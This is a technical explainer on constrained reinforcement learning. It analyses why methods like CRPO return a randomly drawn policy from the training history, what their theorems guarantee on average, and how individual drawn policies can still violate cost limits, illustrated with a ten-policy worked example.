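# Returning a randomly drawn policy from the training history in safe reinforcement learning: what is guaranteed and how constraints are still violated

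## Constrained reinforcement learning and the choice of a final policy

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm or expense. For example, a robot should run without overloading its joints, and a network controller should maximise throughput while keeping enough users connected. Training produces a new policy after each update, and someone must eventually choose one to deploy. Some algorithms keep the policies that looked acceptable during training and return one of them at random, rather than returning the last policy, which would be the obvious choice. Their mathematical guarantees concern the average over that random draw. Algorithms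 do this partly because of the structure of constrained problems and partly because of the history of optimisation theory.

### The constrained problem

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In the version that Xu, Lang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, use, a policy π assigns to every state a probability distribution over actions. Each step yields a reward c_0 and one or more costs c_1, …, c_p. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count for less. The expected total reward is

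J_0(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t c_0(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ],

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t. The expected total costs J_1(π), …, J_p(π) have the same form, with the costs in place of the reward. Each cost has a limit d_i, and the problem is to

maximise J_0(π) subject to J_i(π) ≤ d_i for every i.

Many authors instead write the constraints as quantities that must reach a threshold. Changing the sign converts one form into the other.

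A limit on J_i applies to the expected cost, so the cost of a single episode (one run of the policy from start to finish) can exceed it. Suppose the limit is 10. A policy that has zero cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 1,000 in the remaining one has an expected cost of exactly 10, so it satisfies the constraint. A cap on the worst episode, or on the probability of a bad one, would be a stronger requirement. When the policy is also chosen at random, the expected cost is averaged over policies as well as episodes.

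### Why the best policy may have to randomise

In an ordinary problem without constraints, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. With constraints, this may no longer hold. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using a bandit, a problem in which the agent picks one of several actions. Restated in terms of costs, the first action earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, the second has no reward or cost, and the limit on expected cost is 0.3. Always taking the first action exceeds the limit, and always taking the second earns nothing. An agent that takes the first action with probability 0.3 has an expected cost and an expected reward of 0.3, and no policy within the limit does better. This optimal policy meets the limit in expectation, but 30% of the time it incurs a cost of 1, well over the limit.

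Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses a similar two-state example to show that the best deterministic policy can fall short of the optimum by as much as the whole gap between the best and the worst policy. The right amount of randomness in this example also depends on how likely the agent is to start in each state, so no single stationary policy is best from every starting point. Szepesvári concedes that it is hard to persuade engineers to accept randomisation, because it raises questions of accountability and explainability. But requiring a deterministic policy is also difficult, because even checking whether one exists that meets the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

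### Occupancy measures and multipliers

Expected reward is an awkward function of the policy, since the probability of an action now multiplies the probabilities of everything that follows. A change of variables removes the difficulty. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair:

ν_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The sum of the expected rewards or costs of all pairs, each weighted by the pair's share, is (1 − γ) times J_0 or J_i, so these totals are linear in the occupancy measure. The possible occupancy measures form a convex set, because any weighted average of two of them is the occupancy measure of some single policy. With finitely many states and actions, one can compute this policy by dividing each action's share in a state by the state's share. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) writes the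 CMDP as a linear program in these variables.

Most algorithms do not solve that program directly, because realistic problems have far too many states. They work with the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J_0(π) − Σ_i λ_i (J_i(π) − d_i), with every λ_i ≥ 0.

The weights λ_i are the Lagrange multipliers, and each sets how much one unit of cost lowers L. With the multipliers fixed, maximising L over policies is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single combined reward. The maximum is at least the reward of the best policy that satisfies the constraints, because the terms added to J_0 are never negative for such a policy. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that make this upper bound as small as possible. Strong duality holds when the smallest bound equals the best reward achievable under the constraints.

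Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved strong duality for CMDPs, assuming that rewards are bounded and that at least one policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition). Their proof uses the convexity just described. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different settings of the limits, some policy has that average as its own occupancy measure. This policy meets the averaged limits and earns the averaged reward. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limits, which together with Slater's condition implies that the duality gap is zero.

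Strong duality gives the optimal value but not necessarily an optimal policy. In the two-action bandit, a policy that takes the first action with probability p has the Lagrangian L = p − λ(p − 0.3). The upper bound is smallest at λ = 1, where it equals the true optimum of 0.3. But at λ = 1, L equals 0.3 for every p, so always taking the first action also maximises the Lagrangian, even though it exceeds the limit of 0.3.

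This is why training histories tend to oscillate. A primal-dual method alternates between updating the policy and the multipliers. When λ is below 1, the updates push the bandit policy towards the first action. The cost then exceeds the limit, λ rises past 1, and the updates push the policy back towards the second. Lu and colleagues ran such a method on this bandit for 1,000 updates, and its iterates (the policies after each update) kept oscillating. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the difficulty extends beyond bandits. It studies an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and shows that no fixed weighting of the rewards guarantees a policy that does so. In the paper's analysis, the behaviour generated by continual updating meets the constraints in the long run, but stopping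 at some update does not guarantee a near-optimal policy.

### Four things an algorithm can return

An algorithm that has run for T updates can return its last iterate. This requires storing only one policy, but its guarantee is the hardest of the four to prove. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move while keeping its height under a limit. The learning curve looked stable when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground, so its final behaviour depended on when training stopped. Guarantees for the final policy exist for methods that damp the oscillation through regularisation or a modified gradient step.

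Returning the best-looking iterate takes nearly as little storage, because the algorithm only has to keep the best one so far and its scores. In a problem with one objective the proof is also easy, since the smallest error in a list never exceeds the average error, and any bound on the average therefore carries over. Finding that iterate is harder. *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (Ghadimi and Lan, 2013) points out that, in optimisation with noisy gradients, the quality of each iterate has to be estimated by extra simulation, which takes computation and introduces errors of its own. With constraints, there may also be no good iterate to find. If a training history on the bandit consists of 300 policies that always take the first action and 700 that always take the second, the average reward and the average cost are both 0.3, exactly as at the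 optimum, but no policy in the history comes near the optimum on both.

Averaging is the classical remedy for oscillation. It works for convex problems, where the error at the average point is at most the average of the errors, and a running sum takes no more memory than a single point. This guarantee does not apply to neural network policies, because J_0 and J_i are not convex or concave in the network's parameters, and Moskovitz and colleagues call averaging those parameters ineffective. Averaging occupancy measures would be exact, but it requires a table with an entry for every state and action. The remaining option is the mixture policy, which picks one stored policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Its expected reward and costs are the averages over the stored policies, even without convexity, but every policy in the mixture must stay in memory.

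A random draw selects one stored policy, which is then deployed permanently. In expectation over the draw, its reward and costs equal those of the mixture policy, so the same proof covers both, but the two can differ sharply in use. On the bandit history of 300 and 700 policies, the mixture meets the limit on average over many episodes, while a single draw has a 30% chance of selecting a policy that incurs a cost of 1, more than three times the limit, in every episode.

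Drawing a policy at random does not require storing the whole training history. Ghadimi and Lan observe that one can draw the index R before training starts and stop after R updates, since later updates would not affect the returned policy. This does not work when only some iterates qualify and it is not known in advance which ones. Storing one policy is still enough if the k-th qualifying iterate replaces the stored one with probability 1/k, which makes every qualifying iterate equally likely to be returned.

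### Where the random draw comes from

Ghadimi and Lan introduced the randomly chosen output to prove something about nonconvex functions, for which averaging has no justification. Their method takes ordinary gradient steps on a function f using noisy gradients, and the aim is a point where the true gradient is close to zero. The argument is short enough to follow in full. Let α be the step size, M a constant that limits how fast the gradient can change, and σ² a bound on the variance of the noise. In expectation, each step lowers f by at least (α − Mα²/2) times the squared length of the gradient, less a noise term of at most Mα²σ²/2. Over N steps the total decrease cannot exceed f(x_1) − f*, the distance from the starting value to the lowest possible value. Adding up the steps gives

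(α − Mα²/2) Σ_k E‖∇f(x_k)‖² ≤ f(x_1) − f* + N M α² σ²/2.

The inequality bounds a sum over all iterates. Dividing by N(α − Mα²/2) turns the left side into the mean squared gradient over the N iterates, which is the expected squared gradient at an iterate chosen uniformly at random. The bound therefore applies to the output, without any further assumption, if the output is drawn this way. With α proportional to 1/√N, the right side shrinks at the rate 1/√N. If the step size varies, the same argument works when each iterate is drawn with probability proportional to its step's weight in the sum. Ghadimi and Lan state that stopping early under a uniform draw saves only half the computation on average, and that their primary goal was the new convergence result.

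They also considered this guarantee too weak for a single run, since Markov's inequality shows only that the squared gradient at the drawn point exceeds ten times the bound with probability at most one in ten. They therefore added a second phase that takes the outputs of several independent runs, estimates the gradient at each from additional samples, and keeps the one with the smallest estimate. Even the weak single-run guarantee depends on squared gradients never being negative. But a signed constraint violation is negative whenever a policy stays under its limit, so one policy's slack can offset another's excess in the average.

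The constrained methods descend from a subgradient method that Polyak published in 1967. Each step uses a subgradient of the objective when the constraint holds to within a tolerance, and a subgradient of the constraint otherwise. In *Algorithms for Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints*, Lan and Zhou (2016) adapted the method to problems where both functions are available only through noisy samples, calling the result cooperative stochastic approximation. *Solving Stochastic Optimization with Expectation Constraints Efficiently* (2021) describes their method as the first attempt to apply stochastic approximation to a problem with an expectation constraint. Polyak's method returns the near-feasible iterate with the lowest objective value, whereas Lan and Zhou's returns a weighted average of the near-feasible iterates. Convexity ensures that this average violates the constraint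 by no more than the average tolerance.

Only their second algorithm uses a random draw. It handles problems where the constraint applies to parameters of the objective, and it chooses a parameter-decision pair at random instead of averaging the pairs. This is probably because the objective may be nonconvex in the two variables jointly, so an average of good pairs may not be good.

Xu and colleagues adapted the scheme to reinforcement learning as constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO), which alternates between raising reward and lowering any cost that exceeds its limit. They cite cooperative stochastic approximation as their inspiration but note that it handles only convex problems with a single constraint, whereas a CMDP is nonconvex in the policy and may have several. Because the weighted average is not justified without convexity, CRPO instead returns a policy drawn uniformly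 at random from the near-feasible iterates. Its convergence theorems bound reward loss and constraint violation in expectation over that draw.

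## How the returned policy is collected and drawn

During training, CRPO collects the candidates for its final draw. It starts with an initial policy and an empty set N_0, then makes T updates. Before each update it tests the current policy once, and at the end it can return only a policy that passed.

### The training loop

At update t, CRPO goes through these steps:

1. Run the current policy π_t and estimate its expected total reward, Ĵ_0, and its expected total costs, Ĵ_1, …, Ĵ_p.
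2. Compare each cost estimate Ĵ_i with d_i + η, the limit plus the tolerance.
3. If every cost passes, add π_t to N_0 and take one update step that raises the reward.
4. If any cost fails, leave π_t out of N_0 and take one update step that lowers a cost that failed. When several fail, Xu and colleagues choose one of them at random.

After the last update, CRPO returns one member of N_0, chosen uniformly at random.

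The action value Q_i(s, a) is the expected total reward (for i = 0) or cost (for i ≥ 1) of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. CRPO learns these values from experience and averages them over sampled states and actions to obtain the estimate Ĵ_i. It also uses them to update the policy. The theoretical analysis uses the natural policy gradient. For a policy stored as a table, a reward step multiplies the probability of each action by exp(α Q_0(s, a)/(1 − γ)), where α is the step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. A cost step uses −Q_i in place of Q_0. Other standard policy updates also work, as long as each step improves the chosen quantity.

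Each CRPO step improves either the reward or one cost and ignores everything else. When a policy is just within the limit, the step improves only the reward and may well push the next policy over the limit, where the following step reduces only a cost and may lose a good deal of reward. Policies in the training history can therefore cross the limit repeatedly, even though CRPO has no multipliers.

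The admission test does not use the reward estimate, so a useless policy enters N_0 if its cost is low enough. Suppose a robot's first policy barely moves it and incurs almost no cost. CRPO admits that policy and every later one until the cost first passes the bound. If this takes 200 of 1,000 updates, and half of the remaining 800 policies pass the test, then a third of N_0 comes from the period when the robot was still learning to move. A designer could discard these early policies before drawing, but CRPO's theorems apply to draws from the full set and would not cover this change.

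CRPO never tests the policy produced by the last update, so it cannot return that policy. If no policy passes the test during training, N_0 stays empty and CRPO has no policy to return. The theorems exclude this case by requiring a large enough tolerance.

### Ten policies as an example

This invented example has one cost, with a limit of 25 and a tolerance of 1. The estimates are exact, and the ten policies are not numbered in training order.

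| Policy | Expected cost | Expected reward | Admitted (cost at most 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 60 | yes |
| 2 | 31 | 82 | no |
| 3 | 25.5 | 70 | yes |
| 4 | 17 | 35 | yes |
| 5 | 28 | 78 | no |
| 6 | 25.8 | 71 | yes |
| 7 | 15 | 30 | yes |
| 8 | 30 | 80 | no |
| 9 | 25 | 66 | yes |
| 10 | 26.4 | 72 | no |

CRPO admits six policies to the set it draws from, with a mean cost of 22.05 and a mean reward of 55.3. An averaged guarantee applies to these two means. Policies 3 and 6 exceed the cost limit by 0.5 and 0.8, so the draw returns a violating policy one time in three. Both violations are smaller than the tolerance.

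The reward is much less predictable, ranging from 30 to 71. Policies 4 and 7 earn about half as much as the other four admitted policies, and the draw returns one of them a third of the time. Without these two, the mean cost would be 25.08, which is over the limit. This is error cancellation inside the admitted set, but it is mild here because the test keeps every violation below 1.

### Which policies should be in the draw

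CRPO uses the tolerance during training to choose whether the next step improves reward or lowers a cost, and at the end to select the candidates for the random draw. The next table isolates the second use by applying different filters to the same ten policies.

| Candidates for the draw | Number | Mean cost | Mean reward | Chance of exceeding 25 | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0 | 4 | 20.25 | 47.8 | 0% | none |
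| η = 1 | 6 | 22.05 | 55.3 | 33% | 0.8 |
| η = 2 | 7 | 22.67 | 57.7 | 43% | 1.4 |
| η = 5 | 9 | 24.08 | 62.4 | 56% | 5 |
| Whole history | 10 | 24.77 | 64.4 | 60% | 6 |

The whole history has the highest mean reward, and its mean cost meets the limit, but six of its ten policies exceed the limit, three of them by 3 or more. A guarantee for the average over the whole history allows this, whereas the admission test limits how bad any single candidate can be.

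With η = 0, every candidate meets the limit. The mean reward is lower, because this filter removes policies 3 and 6, which have the two highest rewards in the admitted set, and keeps policies 4 and 7. Requiring a minimum reward would remove policies 4 and 7.

In a real run, a smaller tolerance would also change the training history, since CRPO would take more cost steps and fewer reward steps. A designer can avoid this by training with one tolerance and then applying a stricter one to the stored policies before drawing. The theorems do not cover this draw either, but it needs no further training.

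The tolerance is in the same units as the total cost. A tolerance of 0.5 is 2% of a limit of 25 but half of a limit of 1, so a setting that works on one task may be far too loose on another. Estimation error can also admit policies whose true cost is slightly above the limit plus the tolerance. If the estimates can be off by 0.5, CRPO may measure the cost of policy 10 as 25.9 instead of 26.4 and admit it. The true cost of an admitted policy can therefore exceed the limit by as much as the tolerance plus the estimation error.

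### One permanent draw or a new draw for each episode

CRPO draws one policy from N_0 and returns it. The alternative is to keep all of N_0 and run it as a mixture policy, drawing a new policy at the start of each episode. In the example, the mixture runs a policy whose expected cost is above the limit of 25 in a third of its episodes. A single draw has a one-in-three chance of picking such a policy, which then runs in every episode.

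The better choice depends on what the limit protects. If it protects an energy budget or an allowance for wear, the total over many episodes matters, and the mixture controls that total. If every policy in use must meet the limit, the mixture only spreads the violations over time. Deploying many copies has a similar effect. A company that gives each of 1,000 robots its own permanent draw can expect an average cost near 22.05 across the fleet, with about 333 robots permanently over the limit.

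A mixture policy must follow the same drawn policy for a whole episode. If it switched partway through, one policy would continue from states that another had reached, and the expected cost would no longer be the average of the stored policies' costs. A controller that runs without natural breaks therefore has no obvious time to draw a new policy. Averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state also fails to preserve the average cost, because the policies reach that state with different frequencies.

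### Storing the candidates

Keeping every admitted policy takes little storage when the networks are small. In one set of experiments in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) trained policies with two hidden layers of 64 units for 10 million steps, in epochs of 20,000 steps. For a robot with 11 sensor readings and three joints, such a network has about 5,000 weights and takes roughly 20 kilobytes. Saving one copy per epoch gives 500 policies, or about 10 megabytes. If each policy had a billion weights, at four bytes each, the 500 copies would need 2 terabytes.

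In *A Policy Efficient Reduction Approach to Convex Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reduce the number of policies that a mixture method must store. They report that earlier methods had to store dozens to hundreds of networks even on some simple tasks, and that in theory the number grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. Their method stores at most m + 1 policies, where m is the number of measured quantities, such as the reward and each cost.

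The method treats each policy as a point whose coordinates are its m expected totals. A mixture is a weighted average of these points, and in m dimensions any such average needs at most m + 1 of them. After training each new policy, the algorithm recalculates the weights and deletes every policy whose weight is zero. This reduced memory use by an order of magnitude on a navigation task with neural networks.

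The ten-policy example has two measured quantities, so three policies are enough to reproduce the averages of the admitted set. A mixture that runs policy 1 in 34.3% of episodes, policy 6 in 36.7% and policy 7 in 29.0% has the same mean cost of 22.05 and the same mean reward of 55.3. But the chance of running a policy over the limit rises from 33.3% to 36.7%, and that policy is now always policy 6, the worse of the two that exceed the limit.

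A single permanent draw needs room for only one policy, thanks to the replacement rule described earlier, which is known as reservoir sampling. The k-th admitted policy enters with probability 1/k. It then survives the next admission with probability k/(k + 1), the one after that with probability (k + 1)/(k + 2), and so on. If CRPO admits n policies in total, these factors multiply to

(1/k) · (k/(k + 1)) · … · ((n − 1)/n) = 1/n,

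which is the same for every k.

The drawback of storing only one policy is that no other is left to fall back on if it performs badly in a test after training. A compromise is to store r policies in a reservoir. The first r admitted policies all enter, and after that the k-th admitted policy enters with probability r/k and replaces a random member. When training ends, the reservoir holds r different policies, a uniform sample of the admitted set, that can be tested before deployment.

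### What CRPO's experiments measured

Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two simulated control tasks: Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Acrobot, where it swings up a two-link pendulum. They set η to 0.5 and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. They updated the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard method that limits how far each update can change the policy. They compared CRPO with a primal-dual method and with unconstrained TRPO.

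CRPO's costs fell below the limits much sooner than the primal-dual method's and then stayed very close to the limits. CRPO also earned much more reward, which Xu and colleagues attribute to this closeness, since a policy that uses its whole cost allowance can earn more reward.

These results almost certainly describe the current policy during training rather than the randomly drawn one. The curves plot reward and cost against the number of training episodes, and CRPO's costs start above the limits before they fall. Policies in N_0 have estimated costs at most 0.5 above the limits at any stage of training, so they could not produce such a start. The curves therefore include policies that CRPO left out of N_0, and they do not show how much reward or cost varies between draws.

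Averaging over seeds can also hide oscillation within single runs, as it did for the walker that Moskovitz and colleagues trained. The curves are good evidence that CRPO quickly brings the average cost to the limit, but they give little information about the one policy a user would receive.

The conference slides by Xu and colleagues state the convergence theorem for w_T, which would normally denote the parameters of the last policy, but the theorem in the paper concerns the randomly drawn output.

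### What later methods return

Several later algorithms build on CRPO's loop, but the three discussed here do not return a uniform draw from the admitted set in practice.

Gu and colleagues aimed to reduce the oscillation between reward steps and cost steps. Their method, projection constraint-rectified policy optimisation (PCRPO), replaces CRPO's single threshold with a band around the limit, from d_i + h⁻ to d_i + h⁺, where h⁻ is negative and h⁺ positive. Above the band it takes a pure cost step and below the band a pure reward step. Inside the band it combines the gradient g_r, which raises reward, with the gradient g_c, which lowers cost. When the two point in broadly the same direction, PCRPO averages them. When the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, it first removes from each the part that works against the other:

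g_r⁺ = g_r − (g_r · g_c / |g_c|²) g_c,  g_c⁺ = g_c − (g_c · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r,

and then averages the results. To first order, g_r⁺ raises reward without changing the cost, and g_c⁺ lowers the cost without changing the reward.

On a simulated walker with a cost limit of 40, Gu and colleagues tried several bands, including a fixed one from 20 below to 20 above the limit and one that shrank to zero during training. With the shrinking band, the cost converged to the limit while the reward stayed high. They report that every version balanced reward and safety better than CRPO.

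PCRPO returns its current policy when training ends, rather than drawing one from an admitted set. The accompanying theorem shows that each combined step increases a function whose gradient is g_r + g_c, which amounts to reward minus cost. This does not bound the returned policy's constraint violation, because the difference can grow while the cost rises, as long as the reward rises faster.

A successor, efficient safe policy optimisation (ESPO), keeps the three kinds of step and also varies the number of samples, collecting more when the reward and cost gradients conflict. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, prove that ESPO converges at the same rate as CRPO and extend the result to PCRPO. But the theorem applies to a policy drawn at random from the whole training history, with probabilities constructed for the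 proof. The paper states that the draw is only for the theoretical analysis and that in practice one can output the final policy. A user of ESPO or PCRPO who does this deploys a policy to which the theorem does not apply.

In the ESPO paper, Gu and colleagues report a comparison in which CRPO spent 35.6% of its steps improving reward, while ESPO spent 99.4% improving reward either alone or together with cost. CRPO takes a reward step exactly when it admits a policy, so it must have admitted only about 36% of the training history in that comparison. The other 64% of policies had estimated costs above the limit plus the tolerance.

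Rectified robust policy optimisation (RRPO) stays closer to CRPO but selects the returned policy instead of drawing it at random. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticises CRPO for oscillating near the boundary and keeping no record of the best reward that a feasible policy has achieved. RRPO adds a reward threshold d_0 to the admission test. When a policy meets all the cost constraints and this threshold, each to within the tolerance, RRPO stores it as the output and sets d_0 to its reward. Each new output replaces the old one, so storage is no longer a problem.

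The printed pseudocode leaves some implementation questions open. The rule's stated purpose is to keep the feasible policy with the highest reward, but a new policy qualifies even if its reward is slightly below d_0, so the threshold can fall by up to the tolerance each time a policy is stored. The branch that stores a policy also contains no update step. With exact estimates, training would stop changing the policy once one qualified, so a working version presumably takes a reward step there, as CRPO does.

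RRPO also differs from CRPO in using the worst expected reward and costs over a set of possible environments, whereas CRPO's test applies only to the environment in which it collected its data. In a small grid world, Ma and colleagues trained both algorithms where every move succeeded, then tested them where the agent sometimes slipped. CRPO learned the shortest path, which risks violating the constraint when the agent slips, while RRPO learned a longer, safer one. This result demonstrates the value of worst-case estimates, but it cannot show whether choosing a policy is better than drawing one.

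A separate experiment on a simulated running robot with an energy constraint comes closer to answering that question. Ma and colleagues gave CRPO the same worst-case estimates as RRPO, so the two methods differed only in RRPO's threshold and its tracking of the best feasible policy. The reward of CRPO's output varied substantially more, which they attribute to the random sampling of the output policy. In the ten-policy example, the draw alone gives the expected reward a standard deviation of 16.6 around a mean of 55.3. However, the experiment compared only the variance of the reward, not how often the drawn policies broke the energy constraint.

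Choosing the admitted policy with the highest reward can still return one that violates the constraint. In the example, it would return policy 6, which has a reward of 71 and the highest cost in the admitted set, 25.8. Where more reward tends to come with more cost, this rule favours policies whose cost is near the most the tolerance allows. With noisy estimates, it also favours policies whose reward was overestimated or whose cost was underestimated. The uniform draw does not favour any of these policies, but it is just as likely to return policy 7, which has a reward of 30, as policy 6.

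## What is guaranteed when only near-feasible policies can be drawn

Xu and colleagues proved two convergence theorems for CRPO, one for policies stored as tables and one for neural networks. Both theorems bound only averages over the random draw, but their proofs also imply that if the estimates made during training are accurate, every policy in the admitted set N_0 exceeds the cost limits by little, if at all. The proofs imply no comparable guarantee for each policy's reward, so a drawn policy can be nearly safe and still perform badly.

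### The theorem for tabular policies

Theorem 1 covers problems with a finite number of states, |S|, and of actions, |A|. The number of updates is T. The softmax policy stores one number for each state-action pair, and in each state the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its number. Before each update, CRPO estimates the action values by temporal-difference (TD) learning. Each TD step moves the estimate for one state-action pair towards the observed reward or cost plus the discounted estimate for the next pair.

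The theorem prescribes a step size α and a tolerance η that both shrink as training gets longer:

α = (1 − γ)^1.5 / √(|S||A|T),  η = C √(|S||A|) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 √T).

With these settings and enough TD steps, the following bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the initial policy:

J_0(π*) − E[J_0(π_out)] ≤ C √(|S||A|) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 √T),

E[J_i(π_out)] − d_i ≤ C′ √(|S||A|) / ((1 − γ)^1.5 √T) for every cost i.

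Here π* is the best policy within the limits and π_out is the policy that CRPO returns. The constants C and C′ depend on the initial policy and on the largest possible reward or cost per step, but not on T.

The probability 1 − δ refers to training. The agent learns from random experience, so its value estimates may be badly wrong, and δ limits how often this causes a training run to fail. The expectation E refers only to the draw and averages over the policies in a fixed admitted set. If a designer sets δ = 0.01 and trains 1,000 times, on average at least 990 runs produce an admitted set whose mean reward and mean costs satisfy the bounds. A smaller δ would make failed runs rarer, but it would not limit the share of poor policies in a successful run's admitted set.

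### How the proof works

The proof concentrates on the runs in which every value estimate is accurate. With enough TD steps, the error of a whole table of action values (the square root of the sum of its squared errors) is at most

e = √((1 − γ)|S||A|/T)

with probability at least 1 − δ/T. The chance that any of the T updates misses this accuracy is therefore at most δ. The cost estimate Ĵ_i is an average of entries in the table, so its error is also at most e. Strictly, admission depends on the estimates of all p costs, whereas the paper counts only one estimate per update. Dividing δ among all (p + 1)T estimates repairs this and adds only a logarithmic factor to the number of TD steps.

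The next step tracks how far the current policy is from π*. Let D_t be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the action probabilities of π* and those of π_t, averaged over the states that π* visits. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies agree in those states. If update t is a reward step, then

α (J_0(π*) − J_0(π_t)) ≤ D_t − D_{t+1} + error terms,

where the error terms come from the step size and the estimates. When π_t earns much less than π*, the left side is large, so the divergence must fall. This follows from the form of the update. A natural policy gradient step raises the probability of actions that are better than the policy's average in a state. The reward gap between π* and π_t is proportional to how much better π*'s actions are than that average. A large gap therefore means that the step makes π*'s actions more likely.

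A cost step obeys the same inequality with J_i(π_t) − J_i(π*) on the left. CRPO takes such a step only when the estimated cost exceeds d_i + η, while the cost of π* is at most d_i, so the difference is at least η − e. Cost steps therefore also move the policy towards π*, so CRPO can make progress overall while switching between reward and costs.

Adding up the inequalities for all T updates cancels every divergence except the first and the last, and leaves

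α Σ_{t in N_0} (J_0(π*) − J_0(π_t)) + α η (T − |N_0|) ≤ B,

where |N_0| is the number of admitted policies. B collects the initial divergence D_0 and the error terms, and with the prescribed step size it does not grow with T. The tolerance must be large enough that αηT is at least 2B. N_0 then cannot be empty, because the left side would equal αηT, which is more than B.

The average reward gap over N_0 is less than the tolerance η. If the total gap is zero or negative, the admitted policies earn at least as much as π* on average. If it is positive, αη(T − |N_0|) must be smaller than B, so CRPO must have admitted more than half of its policies. Their average gap is then at most B/(α|N_0|), which is less than 2B/(αT) and hence less than η.

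In the comparison by Gu and colleagues, CRPO admitted only about 36% of its policies. If that run had met the theorem's conditions, the admitted policies would therefore have earned at least the optimal reward on average.

When the total gap is not positive, the admitted policies earn at least as much as π* on average, but the returned policy itself may not, contrary to the printed proof's conclusion. For example, two admitted policies with gaps of −1 and 1 have a total gap of zero, but half the time the draw returns the worse one, which earns less than π*.

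### How much training the bound requires

Suppose that |S||A| = 100, γ = 0.9 and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so that total rewards range from 0 to 10. With C set to 1, the reward bound is about 316/√T. It falls to 0.5, or 5% of that range, at T = 400,000 updates. The tolerance is then also 0.5, and the estimation error e is 0.005.

Each update also requires about T TD steps, for a total of 160 billion. Halving the target error multiplies the number of updates by 4 and the total number of TD steps by 16.

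The real constant is well above 1. The appendix gives it as about 2(D_0 + 3 + 3c_max + 2c_max²), where c_max is the largest reward or cost per step. The printed constants contain small errors (the tolerance has c_max² where the proof requires 2c_max²), but these do not affect the rate. With 25 states, four actions, c_max = 1 and an initial policy that chooses actions uniformly, D_0 is at most 1.39 and the constant is about 19. The number of updates then rises to about 140 million.

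Other methods need far less data. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) proves that about |S||A|/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples are enough for an error of ε in both reward and cost. This is the same expression as CRPO's T with C = 1, but it counts samples rather than updates. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it gives 400,000 samples instead of 160 billion TD steps. The algorithm uses a simulator that can start from any state-action pair, and it returns a mixture policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves a comparable bound for an agent that learns by running episodes, so the simulator does not explain most of the difference. Theorem 1 establishes that CRPO converges, but it is little help in planning a training budget.

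### Costs are near the limits for every policy, rewards only on average

The theorem bounds the violation on average over the draw, but the proof supports a stronger statement. The admission test keeps every violation within the tolerance plus the estimation error, and in these runs that error is at most e. Therefore

J_i(π) ≤ d_i + η + e for every policy π in N_0 and every cost i.

In the example, no admitted policy exceeds a limit by more than 0.505. This bound applies even to the worst policy in the set, so it does not rely on errors cancelling out. It also does not depend on how CRPO improves its policies, because any policies that passed the same test with equally accurate estimates would satisfy it.

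CRPO does not test each policy's reward as it does the constraints, and the summed inequality limits only the total gap between the rewards of the admitted policies and that of π*. Suppose that CRPO admits 200,000 of the 400,000 policies and that π* earns 8. The total gap can then be as large as 100,000. It reaches that limit if 12,500 of the admitted policies earn nothing and the rest match π*, and the draw then returns a policy that earns nothing 6.25% of the time.

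Together, the two bounds guarantee that N_0 contains at least one good policy. The smallest reward gap is at most the average, so some policy in N_0 loses at most η in reward, and every policy in N_0 violates each limit by at most η + e. An unfiltered history may contain no such policy, as in the bandit history of 300 and 700 policies. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) uses the same step to obtain a guarantee for one policy.

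CRPO could do this too. In the runs the proof considers, its reward estimates are also within e of the truth, so the admitted policy with the highest estimated reward loses at most η + 2e, or 0.51 in the example. Unlike the random draw, this gives a bound on the returned policy itself, but the bound depends on accurate reward estimates.

### What follows for a single draw

By Markov's inequality, if a quantity is never negative and its mean is at most μ, the chance that it reaches any x > 0 is at most μ/x. This does not apply to the suboptimality gap, which can be negative because an admitted policy can exceed a limit slightly and earn more than π*. Many such policies could offset a substantial number of poor ones in the average.

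Strong duality limits this effect. Let λ* be the multipliers that solve the dual problem, and let Λ be their sum. No policy's Lagrangian at λ* exceeds J_0(π*), so for every admitted policy

J_0(π) − J_0(π*) ≤ Σ_i λ*_i (J_i(π) − d_i) ≤ Λ(η + e).

We write b for the right side. With one constraint, each unit of excess cost can add at most λ* units of reward. The concavity that Paternain and colleagues proved also means that relaxing a limit has diminishing returns.

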